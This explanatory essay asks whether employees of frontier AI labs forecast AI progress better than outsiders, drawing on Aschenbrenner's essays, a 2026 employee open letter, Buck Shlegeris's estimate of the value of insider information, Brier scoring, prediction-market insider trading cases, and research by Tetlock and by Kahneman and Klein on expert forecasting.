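# Does working at a frontier AI lab make someone a better forecaster of AI?

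## What does it mean to trust an AI forecast because its author works at a lab?

An AI forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effects. Governments, investors and people choosing a career rely on such forecasts. Many of the best-known ones come from people who work, or once worked, at a frontier lab, one of the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models. Readers often trust these forecasts more because of who made them. Whether they should depends partly on what lab staff know and partly on forecasting skill, which researchers in other fields have measured for decades.

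Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made one of the plainest appeals to insider authority in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He wrote that "a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs" understood what was coming, and he counted himself among them. Others had derided them as crazy, he wrote, but they had trusted the trends and so had correctly predicted the advances of the past few years. He allowed that it "remains to be seen" whether they would be right again. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), recommended the essays to general readers as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations.

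Aschenbrenner also noted that, although he used to work at OpenAI, he had drawn only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. His main argument fits that description, since anyone with the estimates could do the calculation behind it. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he took public estimates of how fast the computing power behind frontier models was growing (about threefold a year), added a similar rate for better algorithms and a further gain from turning chatbots into agents, and extrapolated these trends to 2027.

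Public evidence doesn't cover one part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, though. The labs were running short of internet text to train on, and their research on ways around the shortage was secret. Aschenbrenner argued partly from how a person learns from a dense textbook, and partly from the confidence of industry insiders. He cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed that the shortage would not block progress. Readers can check the growth rates, but they have to trust Amodei's guess because they can't see the labs' research.

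On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on launch day, according to a plain-text copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and more than 1,200 were reported a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their forecast is cautious. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that capabilities then advance faster than anyone can understand or control.

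Press coverage of the open letter focused on the signatories' jobs. The Next Web ran the headline *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reprinted the text and urged readers above all to believe that many lab employees expect automated AI research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow. Even if many employees do expect this, concluding that it will happen requires a further argument.

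### Who counts as an insider

Here, an insider is a current employee or executive of a frontier lab, and a former insider is one who has left. Insiders see the work from very different positions. The list of signatories that akrolsmir copied includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but also a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic, and a content producer at Meta. The recruiter may know little more about the training of the next model than an outsider who reads the news closely. The list also doesn't show what most lab staff think. The researcher Andrew Trask, whose count thezvi reproduced, compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google DeepMind had signed.

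An executive can see the most, including budgets, plans, unreleased models and results from every team, but also speaks for the company to investors, customers and regulators. A technical employee sees much less, because labs keep some projects closed even to their own staff. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and a lab's chief executive. This is one person's guess, and it concerns only the employee's own company. Employees have to rely on rumour for rivals' secrets, as outsiders do.

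A former lab employee's inside knowledge is accurate on their last day of work and becomes more outdated after that. They no longer answer to a manager at the lab, but they may still be bound by a confidentiality agreement.

A professor of machine learning is a domain expert, meaning someone with recognised knowledge of a subject, whether or not anyone has tested their forecasting. She may understand the methods as well as any lab scientist, but she generally first sees a new model when the public does. Many lab insiders are domain experts too, so comparing experts with non-experts can easily miss the effect of working at a lab. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a monthly forecasting survey of 339 experts, recruited top-cited AI scientists and technical staff at frontier companies alongside economists and policy specialists. It compared the forecasts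 by type of expert as well as in total.

### Three claims inside one appeal

Someone who trusts an AI forecast because its author works at a lab is assuming that insiders know relevant facts that outsiders don't, that they turn what they know into more accurate forecasts than other people make, and that they say in public what they believe. Any one of these assumptions can be true while the others are false.

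Knowing a lot about AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting it. As Buck recalls it, the public's reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everybody, including the people who built it, though nobody outside OpenAI could have known more about the system. Some signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" describe similar surprise in the comments beside their names. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google with a decade in AI, wrote that the pace of progress surprises her every few months, however often she updates her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, has spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do and still called the recent pace "a shock". These are recollections, not scored forecasts, and the errors they describe were underestimates rather than hype. Still, someone who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction has a forecasting problem that more information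 has not fixed.

Aschenbrenner's remark about the few hundred people is mostly a claim about their skill. He credited them with taking public trend lines seriously while others scoffed, not with knowing secrets, and he told his readers that doing the same "isn't actually that hard". If he was right, a job at a lab was a sign of good judgement about AI in those years, and an outsider who read the trend lines the same way would have deserved the same trust.

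People who work at a lab may know a lot about AI and still not speak candidly about it. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their companies over risk. The Hill reported that they described themselves as among the few people able to hold the labs accountable, and complained that "broad confidentiality agreements" kept them from speaking. Six withheld their names. If their account is accurate, some of the best-informed people were not free to say what they knew. Insiders who own shares in their company may also have reasons to overstate.

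Joint statements are hard to read as forecasts because their drafters choose words that many people can sign. thezvi admired "Pacing the Frontier" for this and judged its vagueness about the dangers deliberate. Signers' individual comments differ much more than the shared text suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", meaning a point at which AI's ability to build better AI runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who also signed, wrote that he does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Readers can therefore infer from a signature that the person accepts the request, but rather little about what that person expects to happen or when.

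Claims about insiders' knowledge, skill and candour call for different responses. A reader who trusts insiders' knowledge but doubts their forecasting skill should want facts from them and forecasts from someone else. A reader who doubts only their candour should look for what they predict privately or anonymously.

### How a forecast is tested

A scorekeeper can check the skill claim more directly than the other two. The check starts with a question that someone can later settle by a rule stated in advance. Forecasters call this settling resolution. For example, Murphy and colleagues asked their panel whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000, so it is clear which problems count, but someone will have to judge whether AI "substantially assisted."

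The forecaster then gives a probability. The median expert in that panel said 60%. A single outcome can't prove such a forecast wrong, since events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. A scorekeeper can, however, examine many forecasts from the same person together.

One thing to look for is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and square it. The average over all questions is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no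 question. Some tournaments still report it that way.)

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.003 | 0.90 |

A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if the event happens and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who says 80% does better than the person who always says 50% only if the events happen more than 65% of the time.

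An insider can have useful information and still forecast badly. Suppose her access lets her predict events correctly 65% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. If she gives each prediction a 65% chance, her average Brier score is about 0.23 (lower is better), slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. If she says 95% each time, her score is about 0.32, worse than always saying 50%, because her overconfidence outweighs the benefit of her information.

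If someone states a probability $q$ for events that happen with frequency $p$, their average Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The first term is the penalty for stating a probability other than the true frequency, and the second is the uncertainty that remains given what the forecaster can tell about the events. People therefore score best by reporting what they believe, provided their beliefs are sound. An honest mistake and an exaggeration made for effect both add to the score through the gap between $q$ and $p$, so a poor score for an insider's public statements might reflect bad judgement or a lack of candour.

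Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, either. If half of a hundred events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones. A better-informed forecaster might say 80% for fifty of them, of which forty happen, and 20% for the other fifty, of which ten happen. She is just as well calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.16 rather than 0.25, and lower is better. If private information helps insiders, it should help them make this distinction. Comparing insiders with outsiders is fair only if both answer the same questions at the same time, because easy questions and late answers both improve scores.

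Researchers often compare experts with superforecasters, generalists who were among the most accurate participants in past tournaments. Murphy and colleagues use the label for people who placed in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, or who did very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. Earlier research they cite found that superforecasters kept their edge over several years, so luck does not explain it. But the questions in those years were geopolitical, and skill at answering them may not carry over to AI.

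### Why "AGI is close" has no score

AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but definitions differ, and the choice of definition can shift a forecast by years. Within a single chapter, Aschenbrenner described the 2027 milestone both as models able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer and as models as smart as PhDs that could work beside people as colleagues. A system might be able to do AI research well before it could do most other jobs.

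The statement "AGI is close" doesn't define AGI or give a date or a probability. Insiders' statements often supply one of these and omit another. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote beside his signature on "Pacing the Frontier" that the labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, but he gave no date. Michael Tontchev, an engineer at Meta, gave a range of three to ten years, but for "superhuman AI", and he called it "likely", which one reader may take to mean 55% and another 90%. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which could mean 20% or 70%. If 2027 ends without AGI, a 20% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04, which is excellent, while a 70% forecast would get 0.49, which is bad.

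A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The most useful timelines give probabilities for several dates, such as 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2035, so each can be scored once its date passes. The level must also be defined clearly enough that a stranger could tell whether AI has reached it. One common measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

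Someone who believes that AGI is close could make a narrower forecast, such as an 80% chance that METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least one working month for some model before 1 January 2028. The question would be void if METR stopped publishing. But a long time horizon is not AGI, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. Murphy and colleagues found a way to score a broad question. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked which description the panel itself would pick in 2030 as the closest to what had happened. The drawback is that experts' opinions then settle the question.

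## How much do lab employees know that outsiders do not?

In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris guesses that access to a frontier lab's private information would help him about as much as being able to see 2.5 months into the future.

Buck's estimate of about 2.5 months comes from comparing two hypothetical options. He could join a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and learn whatever an employee there normally learns, or he could stay outside and learn today everything he would otherwise know about 2.5 months from now. He thinks he would be indifferent between them.

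His answer depends on how much he already hears. He talks to lab researchers all the time, and sometimes one of them lets slip what looks like an important secret. The crystal ball in his comparison shows him future rumours as well as future news. Someone who relies on published news knows less to begin with, so access to a lab's information would probably be worth more than 2.5 months to her.

Buck says he is not very sure of the figure. It is close to the median view of the lab staff he asked, but he doesn't say how many there were, and he would like someone to run a proper survey. Staff may also underestimate their advantage if they assume outsiders already know what the lab knows. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew about the training method behind its reasoning models.

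The 2.5-month estimate also covers more than forecasting, because Buck asked which information would help him make AI go well. He gave most weight to how labs train their models to be safe. Someone who only wants to predict what AI will be able to do next year would care less about that and more about unreleased models and new training methods, so the right figure for them could be higher or lower.

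### What staff learn first

Lab staff can use new models, or hear about them, before the public. According to Buck, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) about seven months before releasing it. He would have liked to know during those months that the model was more intelligent than people might have expected. By his count, OpenAI also kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. The project, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, in September 2024.

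Staff also know about plans. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalled that while his team was training o1, they already wanted its successors to use tools, such as web search, in the middle of their reasoning. That took about six months to build and release, and it arrived with o3. McGrew also called the idea "pretty obvious", so an outsider might have guessed it, but would not have had confirmation that OpenAI was working on it.

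Secrets about training methods could matter more to a forecaster, because a new method can change how fast AI improves. Buck's best example is the Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022. They describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. Buck writes that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew these laws before DeepMind published them, and that knowing them would have helped an outsider predict progress. Anyone who knew that labs had been dividing their computing power badly could have expected better models from the same amount of computing power.

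OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models quiet as well. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the central method for training them is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. McGrew said OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years, and that the approach then spread to Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek within a few months.

Private information can also lower expectations. Buck thinks OpenAI staff learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. He mentions a published scenario by Josh Clymer that depended partly on such gains. An OpenAI employee who read it at the time might have had good private reasons to doubt it.

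People disagree about how many secrets of this kind remain. Buck suspects there are few, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the leading labs' closed models, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. He would expect a wider gap if the labs were hiding many powerful methods. But he concedes that developers of open models have probably trained them partly on the output of closed ones. A model trained this way can come close to the closed model's ability even if its developers don't know how to build the closed model.

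In the comments on Buck's post, one reader argued that open models are close to the labs' models mainly in coding and computer use, and that their benchmark scores overstate their ability because their developers have less reason to keep test questions out of the training data. That reader still agreed that the labs have few important secrets, and attributed most of their lead to computing power. Another commenter believed that the labs had kept many trade secrets from outside researchers. This commenter could not explain why open models were nevertheless so close, and suggested that the secrets might not matter that much.

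The same commenter described a kind of inside knowledge that the 2.5-month figure may not capture. People at a lab can be thinking about and working on an idea years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Some of these ideas never work, but the commenter found them a much better guide than Twitter posts. Knowing about them might help with forecasts several years ahead, if the insider can tell which ideas will succeed.

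Buck considers safety practice the most important area of private information. He says outsiders know very little about how the leading companies carry out character training, which shapes a model's personality and values, or how they combine safety training with training for ability. A commenter replied that character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes the specification its models should follow and Anthropic writes about its models' characters. Some employees Buck knows changed their views moderately on the risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions after they saw how their company trains its models, but others at frontier labs told him the private information made less difference.

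Employees also see how their company behaves, including how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, and can judge who would make good decisions under pressure. Buck notes that this is hard to assess from outside, though not strictly secret, and that it is hard to generalise from one company to another. An Anthropic employee may be well placed to predict whether Anthropic would delay a risky release, but has no such advantage in predicting what Google would do.

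### What staff do not know

Employees see only part of their own lab's work and little of their rivals', which limits how much inside knowledge can improve their forecasts about AI as a whole. For example, the answer to "Will any company's model pass this test by December?" depends on every lab. An employee who knows that her company's next model will fail the test must still estimate whether another model will pass.

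Lab employees can know their own company's methods in detail without knowing how far its competitors have got. Buck writes that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies.

The public's reaction to ChatGPT surprised its builders for a different reason. They could test the model before release, but not how millions of people would respond. Labs have also misjudged their own growth. Forecasts about jobs, revenue or public opinion depend heavily on how people outside the labs respond, which lab staff don't know in advance.

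Working at a lab may even make someone less aware of outside research. One commenter on Buck's post suggested that employees who are sure that they and their colleagues hold the secret to some capability may disregard work on it elsewhere, just as established companies have known about startup challengers but thought them irrelevant. The worry is plausible, but the commenter gave no examples from AI.

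### Is the gap growing?

Buck thinks that companies now release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, because competitors would overtake a lab that waited. OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 for seven months when it had a large lead, but he doubts that it could do so now. His evidence from 2026 is that Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Mythos about one month after starting to use it internally.

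| Model | What staff knew early | What outsiders got later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining had finished | The released model | About 7 months |
| o1 | The project existed | The released model | About 10 months |
| o3 | Tool use was planned | The released model | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic was using the model | Published test results | About 1 month |

These figures suggest a shrinking gap, but they start at different stages of development. The seven months for GPT-4 start at the end of pretraining, when OpenAI still had further training and testing to do. The single month for Mythos starts when the model was already good enough for Anthropic's staff to use. Anthropic must have finished pretraining it earlier, so counting from the end of pretraining would give a longer gap.

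The Mythos figure also ends at the publication of test results, not at a release. When Buck wrote, Anthropic had not released Mythos and did not plan to. Outsiders could read its scores, while Anthropic's staff could give it new tasks and see where it failed. One commenter on Buck's post argued that reading a lab's results teaches less than running experiments there. The career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company* notes that staff may have stronger models and more computing power than outside researchers. When a lab withholds a model, its employees keep these advantages for longer, even if the lab publishes the scores.

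One case can't establish a trend for 2026. Competition pushes labs to release models sooner, but delaying or shelving a model for safety reasons widens the gap between what employees and outsiders know about it. If such decisions became common, Buck's argument from competition would be much weaker.

Buck expects the gap to shrink for now, but thinks it could later become much larger if one lab pulled clearly ahead, for example because its AI systems had begun to speed up its own research. A lab confident of its lead would have less reason to release its best model. It could use that model internally to build the next one and sell something weaker, so the public would learn less and less about the most capable AI from products on sale. Buck also expects gossip to dry up.

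Faster progress would make each month of private information worth more. If research sped up fourfold, a 2.5-month lead would cover as much progress as a ten-month lead does today. Labs are also selling more finished products, such as coding assistants and research tools, and users can learn less from these about the underlying model.

New rules could slow this down. Buck mentions SB-53, a California law that requires companies to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed far more radical transparency, but Buck sees no political will for the extreme versions.

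### What a lead of 2.5 months would do for a forecast

A simple model with hypothetical figures illustrates how much a lead of this size could help.

Suppose that AI progress is above or below expectations each month, by about the same amount each time, and that each month's surprise is unrelated to the last. Surprises in opposite directions partly cancel out, so a forecast's typical error grows with the square root of the time ahead. A four-year forecast has about twice the error of a one-year forecast.

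Suppose also that an insider knows everything an outsider will know in 2.5 months. If a question settles in $h$ months, the outsider faces $h$ months of surprises and the insider only $h - 2.5$. The insider's typical error is then smaller by the fraction

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{h - 2.5}{h}}$$

| Months until the question settles | Reduction in the insider's typical error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
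| 12 | 11% |
| 24 | 5% |
| 60 | 2% |

On a question that resolves in three months, the insider faces only two weeks of surprises, and her error is less than half the outsider's. At one year her advantage is modest. At five years it is so small that it would be hard to detect in any realistic number of forecasts. Many AGI timelines are at least that long.

The result for long forecasts changes little if errors grow in direct proportion to time instead of with its square root. Errors would grow this way if people were unsure how fast AI is improving in general, because the errors would build up in one direction. The same lead would then cut the error by 83% at three months, 21% at one year and 4% at five years.

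The illustration fails when the secret is a new method that changes the trend. Suppose some measure of AI ability has been doubling every eight months, and a method known only to one lab will make it double every six. An outsider who extends the old trend will be about 8% too low after three months, 29% too low after a year, and more than 80% too low after five years. Here the insider's advantage grows with the length of the forecast, because only she knows the new rate.

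OpenAI's early work on reasoning models may have been a secret of this kind. For about ten months, employees who knew how well it was going had a reason outsiders lacked to expect faster progress. Their advantage in making new forecasts shrank once OpenAI released o1, since outsiders could then revise their own trend lines. Even while a method is secret, insiders have to judge how much it will improve models. The employees who had hoped for massive gains from reinforcement learning on long tasks also knew about a promising method before the public did, but expecting those gains too early would have made their forecasts worse.

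The model also underestimates what insiders know about their own company's decisions. An employee on the launch team may know a product's release date, and a general lead of 2.5 months does not measure how much that knowledge improves a forecast.

### Bets with private information

Some lab staff appear to have used this kind of knowledge to place bets. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents means traders give the event roughly a 30% chance. National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*, a guide for companies, lists product-release dates among the confidential facts that could give an employee an advantage.

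OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report summarised in Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Gizmodo doesn't name the employee or say which events the person bet on, so its account is evidence that someone at a lab traded on private information, but not of how well the bets did.

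Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts that looked as if they came from people with inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser, 13 new accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the announcement, bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, as The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported. The owners may have worked at OpenAI, heard a rumour or guessed well. People who search past trades for suspicious bets tend to notice the ones that won, so suspected insiders may look more accurate than they are.

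The best-documented case involves a Google employee and has nothing to do with AI capabilities. In May 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Prosecutors allege that he looked up confidential data in an internal Google tool and used it to bet on Polymarket, risking about $2.75 million and making a profit of about $1.2 million between October and December 2025. The allegations have not yet been tested in court.

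The bets concerned Google's list of the year's most popular searches. According to the complaint, as reported by Fortune (2026), he bet against an outcome that the market gave an average probability of about 85%, and bet that the musician d4vd would be the most searched person when the market put the chance near zero. Hively (2026) reported in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* that an online observer counted 22 correct predictions out of 23 from the account. A market that gives 85% to an outcome that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.72 on that question, where lower is better. Someone who had seen the answer could score close to 0.

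If the allegations are true, Spagnuolo needed almost no forecasting skill, because he could look up the data behind the answer. An employee who bets on a release date her company has already chosen is in much the same position. Her success would not be evidence that she can predict what AI will do in 2030.

The suspected trades concerned events days or weeks away. That fits the idea that private information helps most with short-range questions, but it is weak evidence about longer-range ones, because a bet on the state of AI in five years would tie up the trader's money until then. Even an insider who knew something useful about 2030 would have little reason to place such a bet.

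Prediction markets can also pass private information on to outsiders. When an informed employee buys a contract, the public price moves towards the truth. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised the financial incentive his site gives people "to divulge information to the market". But companies and prosecutors are now trying to stop such trades. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found few explicit rules among more than 100 firms in March. OpenAI was one of the exceptions, as it had recently banned bets based on confidential information. If these bans work, market prices will reflect less of what lab staff know about upcoming releases.

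## In other fields, do experts and people with inside information forecast better?

A lab employee forecasting AI in 2035 must rely on her expertise and any clues she gets from inside the lab, because she can't look up the answer. Researchers have scored forecasts by people with similar advantages in politics, energy, intelligence work and business.

### Political experts and simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he had sat on a Cold War committee where renowned experts made confident predictions that contradicted one another, and no counterargument seemed to change their minds. He then asked 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years in their specialties, for forecasts with explicit probabilities. The project took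 about 20 years because he had to wait for the outcomes.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives typical questions, such as whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength at the next election, and whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided the probability among the three outcomes, which probably explains why published counts of the forecasts differ. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* gives 82,361 probability estimates, while *Forecasting tournaments tools for increasing transparency and improving debate* (2014) gives about 29,000 predictions, roughly a third as many.

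Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. His lowest benchmark was an imaginary chimp that gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and the experts barely beat it. Collins reports that they did worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward, and much worse than more elaborate statistical models. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports slightly better results, with the average forecaster beating or tying some of the algorithms but losing badly to the better ones.

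Specialists did about as well in their own field as people Tetlock called "dilettantes", who were experts with PhDs forecasting outside their own area. Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than either group. The word "dilettantes" has misled many readers, including Gavin Leech, who wrote *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) with Misha Yagudin for the research consultancy Arb. Leech remembered Tetlock's book as showing that good generalists match experts, until he checked who the dilettantes were.

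So some knowledge helped, but further specialisation added little. If the same holds for AI, a lab scientist should easily beat someone who never reads about AI, but may do no better than a well-read university researcher.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the comparison with the chimp was unfair to the experts because every question was hard and every possible answer was reasonable. If Tetlock had offered "growth of a million per cent" as an option, the chimp would have given it the same chance as the others, and the experts would have looked much better. This is a good reply to the chimp comparison, but it doesn't explain why simple extrapolation beat the experts on the same questions.

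Tetlock found bigger differences between styles of thinking. People he called hedgehogs explained most things through one big idea, while foxes drew on many smaller ones and looked for reasons they might be wrong. Foxes forecast better over both short and long periods, and they learned more from failure. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, gives how much a wrong forecast should change someone's beliefs. Foxes made about 59% of that change and hedgehogs about 19%. If a failed prediction should cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a fox would therefore end up at about 62% and a hedgehog at about 74%. Anyone who is sure that larger models lead to AGI, or sure that they never will, risks making the same errors as a hedgehog, whether or not they work at an AI lab.

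Some hedgehogs protested that the trends they believed in needed more time to develop. They could not all have been right, because some of their trends contradicted each other.

LeCompte also reports that forecasters who appeared more in the media tended to be more overconfident, and that people who did well on short-range questions also did well on long-range ones. An insider's record on one-year forecasts is therefore worth checking before anyone relies on her view of the next decade. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors partly cancelled out. So the median answer in a survey of lab staff may deserve more trust than the boldest employee's prediction, though averaging can't remove an error that all the staff share.

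The experts also gave too little probability to things staying as they were, and specialists made this mistake more than dilettantes did. Considering detailed scenarios made their forecasts worse. When Tetlock asked whether Canada would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When he split the question into storylines involving elections, referendums and recessions, the total rose to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes, because each storyline seemed plausible once the experts had imagined it. Someone who has spent months writing a year-by-year account of how AI will develop may overestimate how likely that account is to come true for the same reason.

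### When experience leads to good judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. They agreed that the environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and that the person needs a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

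Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests come back positive. The early signs exist, and the nurse soon finds out whether she was right. Someone who picks stocks fails the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same category and think this explains Tetlock's results. (They describe his experts as no better than untrained newspaper readers, which is harsher than the undergraduates' scores suggest.)

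A lab researcher makes some forecasts that meet these conditions and others that don't. A rough assessment looks like this:

| Forecast | Reliable cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a change in training will improve a model | Results from smaller experiments | Often days or weeks |
| How the lab's next model will score on an existing test | Scores of earlier models and partly trained ones | Months |
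| When AI will match people at most cognitive work | Trends that may not continue that far | Years or decades, and people may dispute the answer |

Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise, and believe that most professions have it. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Someone can gain confidence from the forecasts she gets to check and carry it over to the ones she doesn't. Kahneman and Klein write that feedback on long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". She can't detect misplaced confidence by introspection, because unskilled intuition can feel just as convincing as skilled intuition.

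Feedback can also mislead when forecasters help cause the outcomes they predict. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early-twentieth-century physician who thought he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. A lab executive who predicts a product and then assigns hundreds of engineers to build it will often be right. His success is a good reason to believe his next prediction about his own products, but not his predictions about things he doesn't control.

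AI may be easier to forecast than politics, because computing power has grown fairly steadily for years, while a coup can depend on one general. Serious long-range forecasts of AI, such as Aschenbrenner's, are arguably calculations rather than intuitions. If so, their accuracy depends mostly on the calculation, not on the forecaster's experience. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. In noisy settings, the formulas did better largely because they were consistent, whereas people given the same facts twice often reach different conclusions.

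### Energy experts and trend lines

Energy technology is closer to AI than politics is, because engineers improve it gradually and its costs leave a numerical record. Forecasters can extend that record with a simple formula. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed one in 1936, which says that cost falls as producers gain experience:

$$C = C_0 \, x^{-b}$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting cost, $x$ is total production to date as a multiple of its starting level, and $b$ measures how fast the cost falls as production grows. Every doubling of total production multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. If that factor is 0.8, the cost falls by 20% with each doubling and has roughly halved after three. A generalised form of Moore's law instead assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested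 six formulas on past data for 62 technologies, and Wright's gave the best forecasts.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares formulas of this kind with expert elicitations, which are structured surveys that ask specialists to estimate future costs and the uncertainty around them. It checks forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts started from various past years and covered up to ten years.

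The four formula-based models forecast costs better than the experts did. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the true value nine times out of ten, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' middle estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a research institute linked to the study. For 2030, Meng and colleagues found that the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', so the experts were more confident despite their worse record.

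The experts and the trend lines both underestimated progress. Their middle forecasts were higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies. The team thinks government policies and market forces changed the energy sector in ways that past data didn't capture. They also warn against generalising from six related technologies over one short period.

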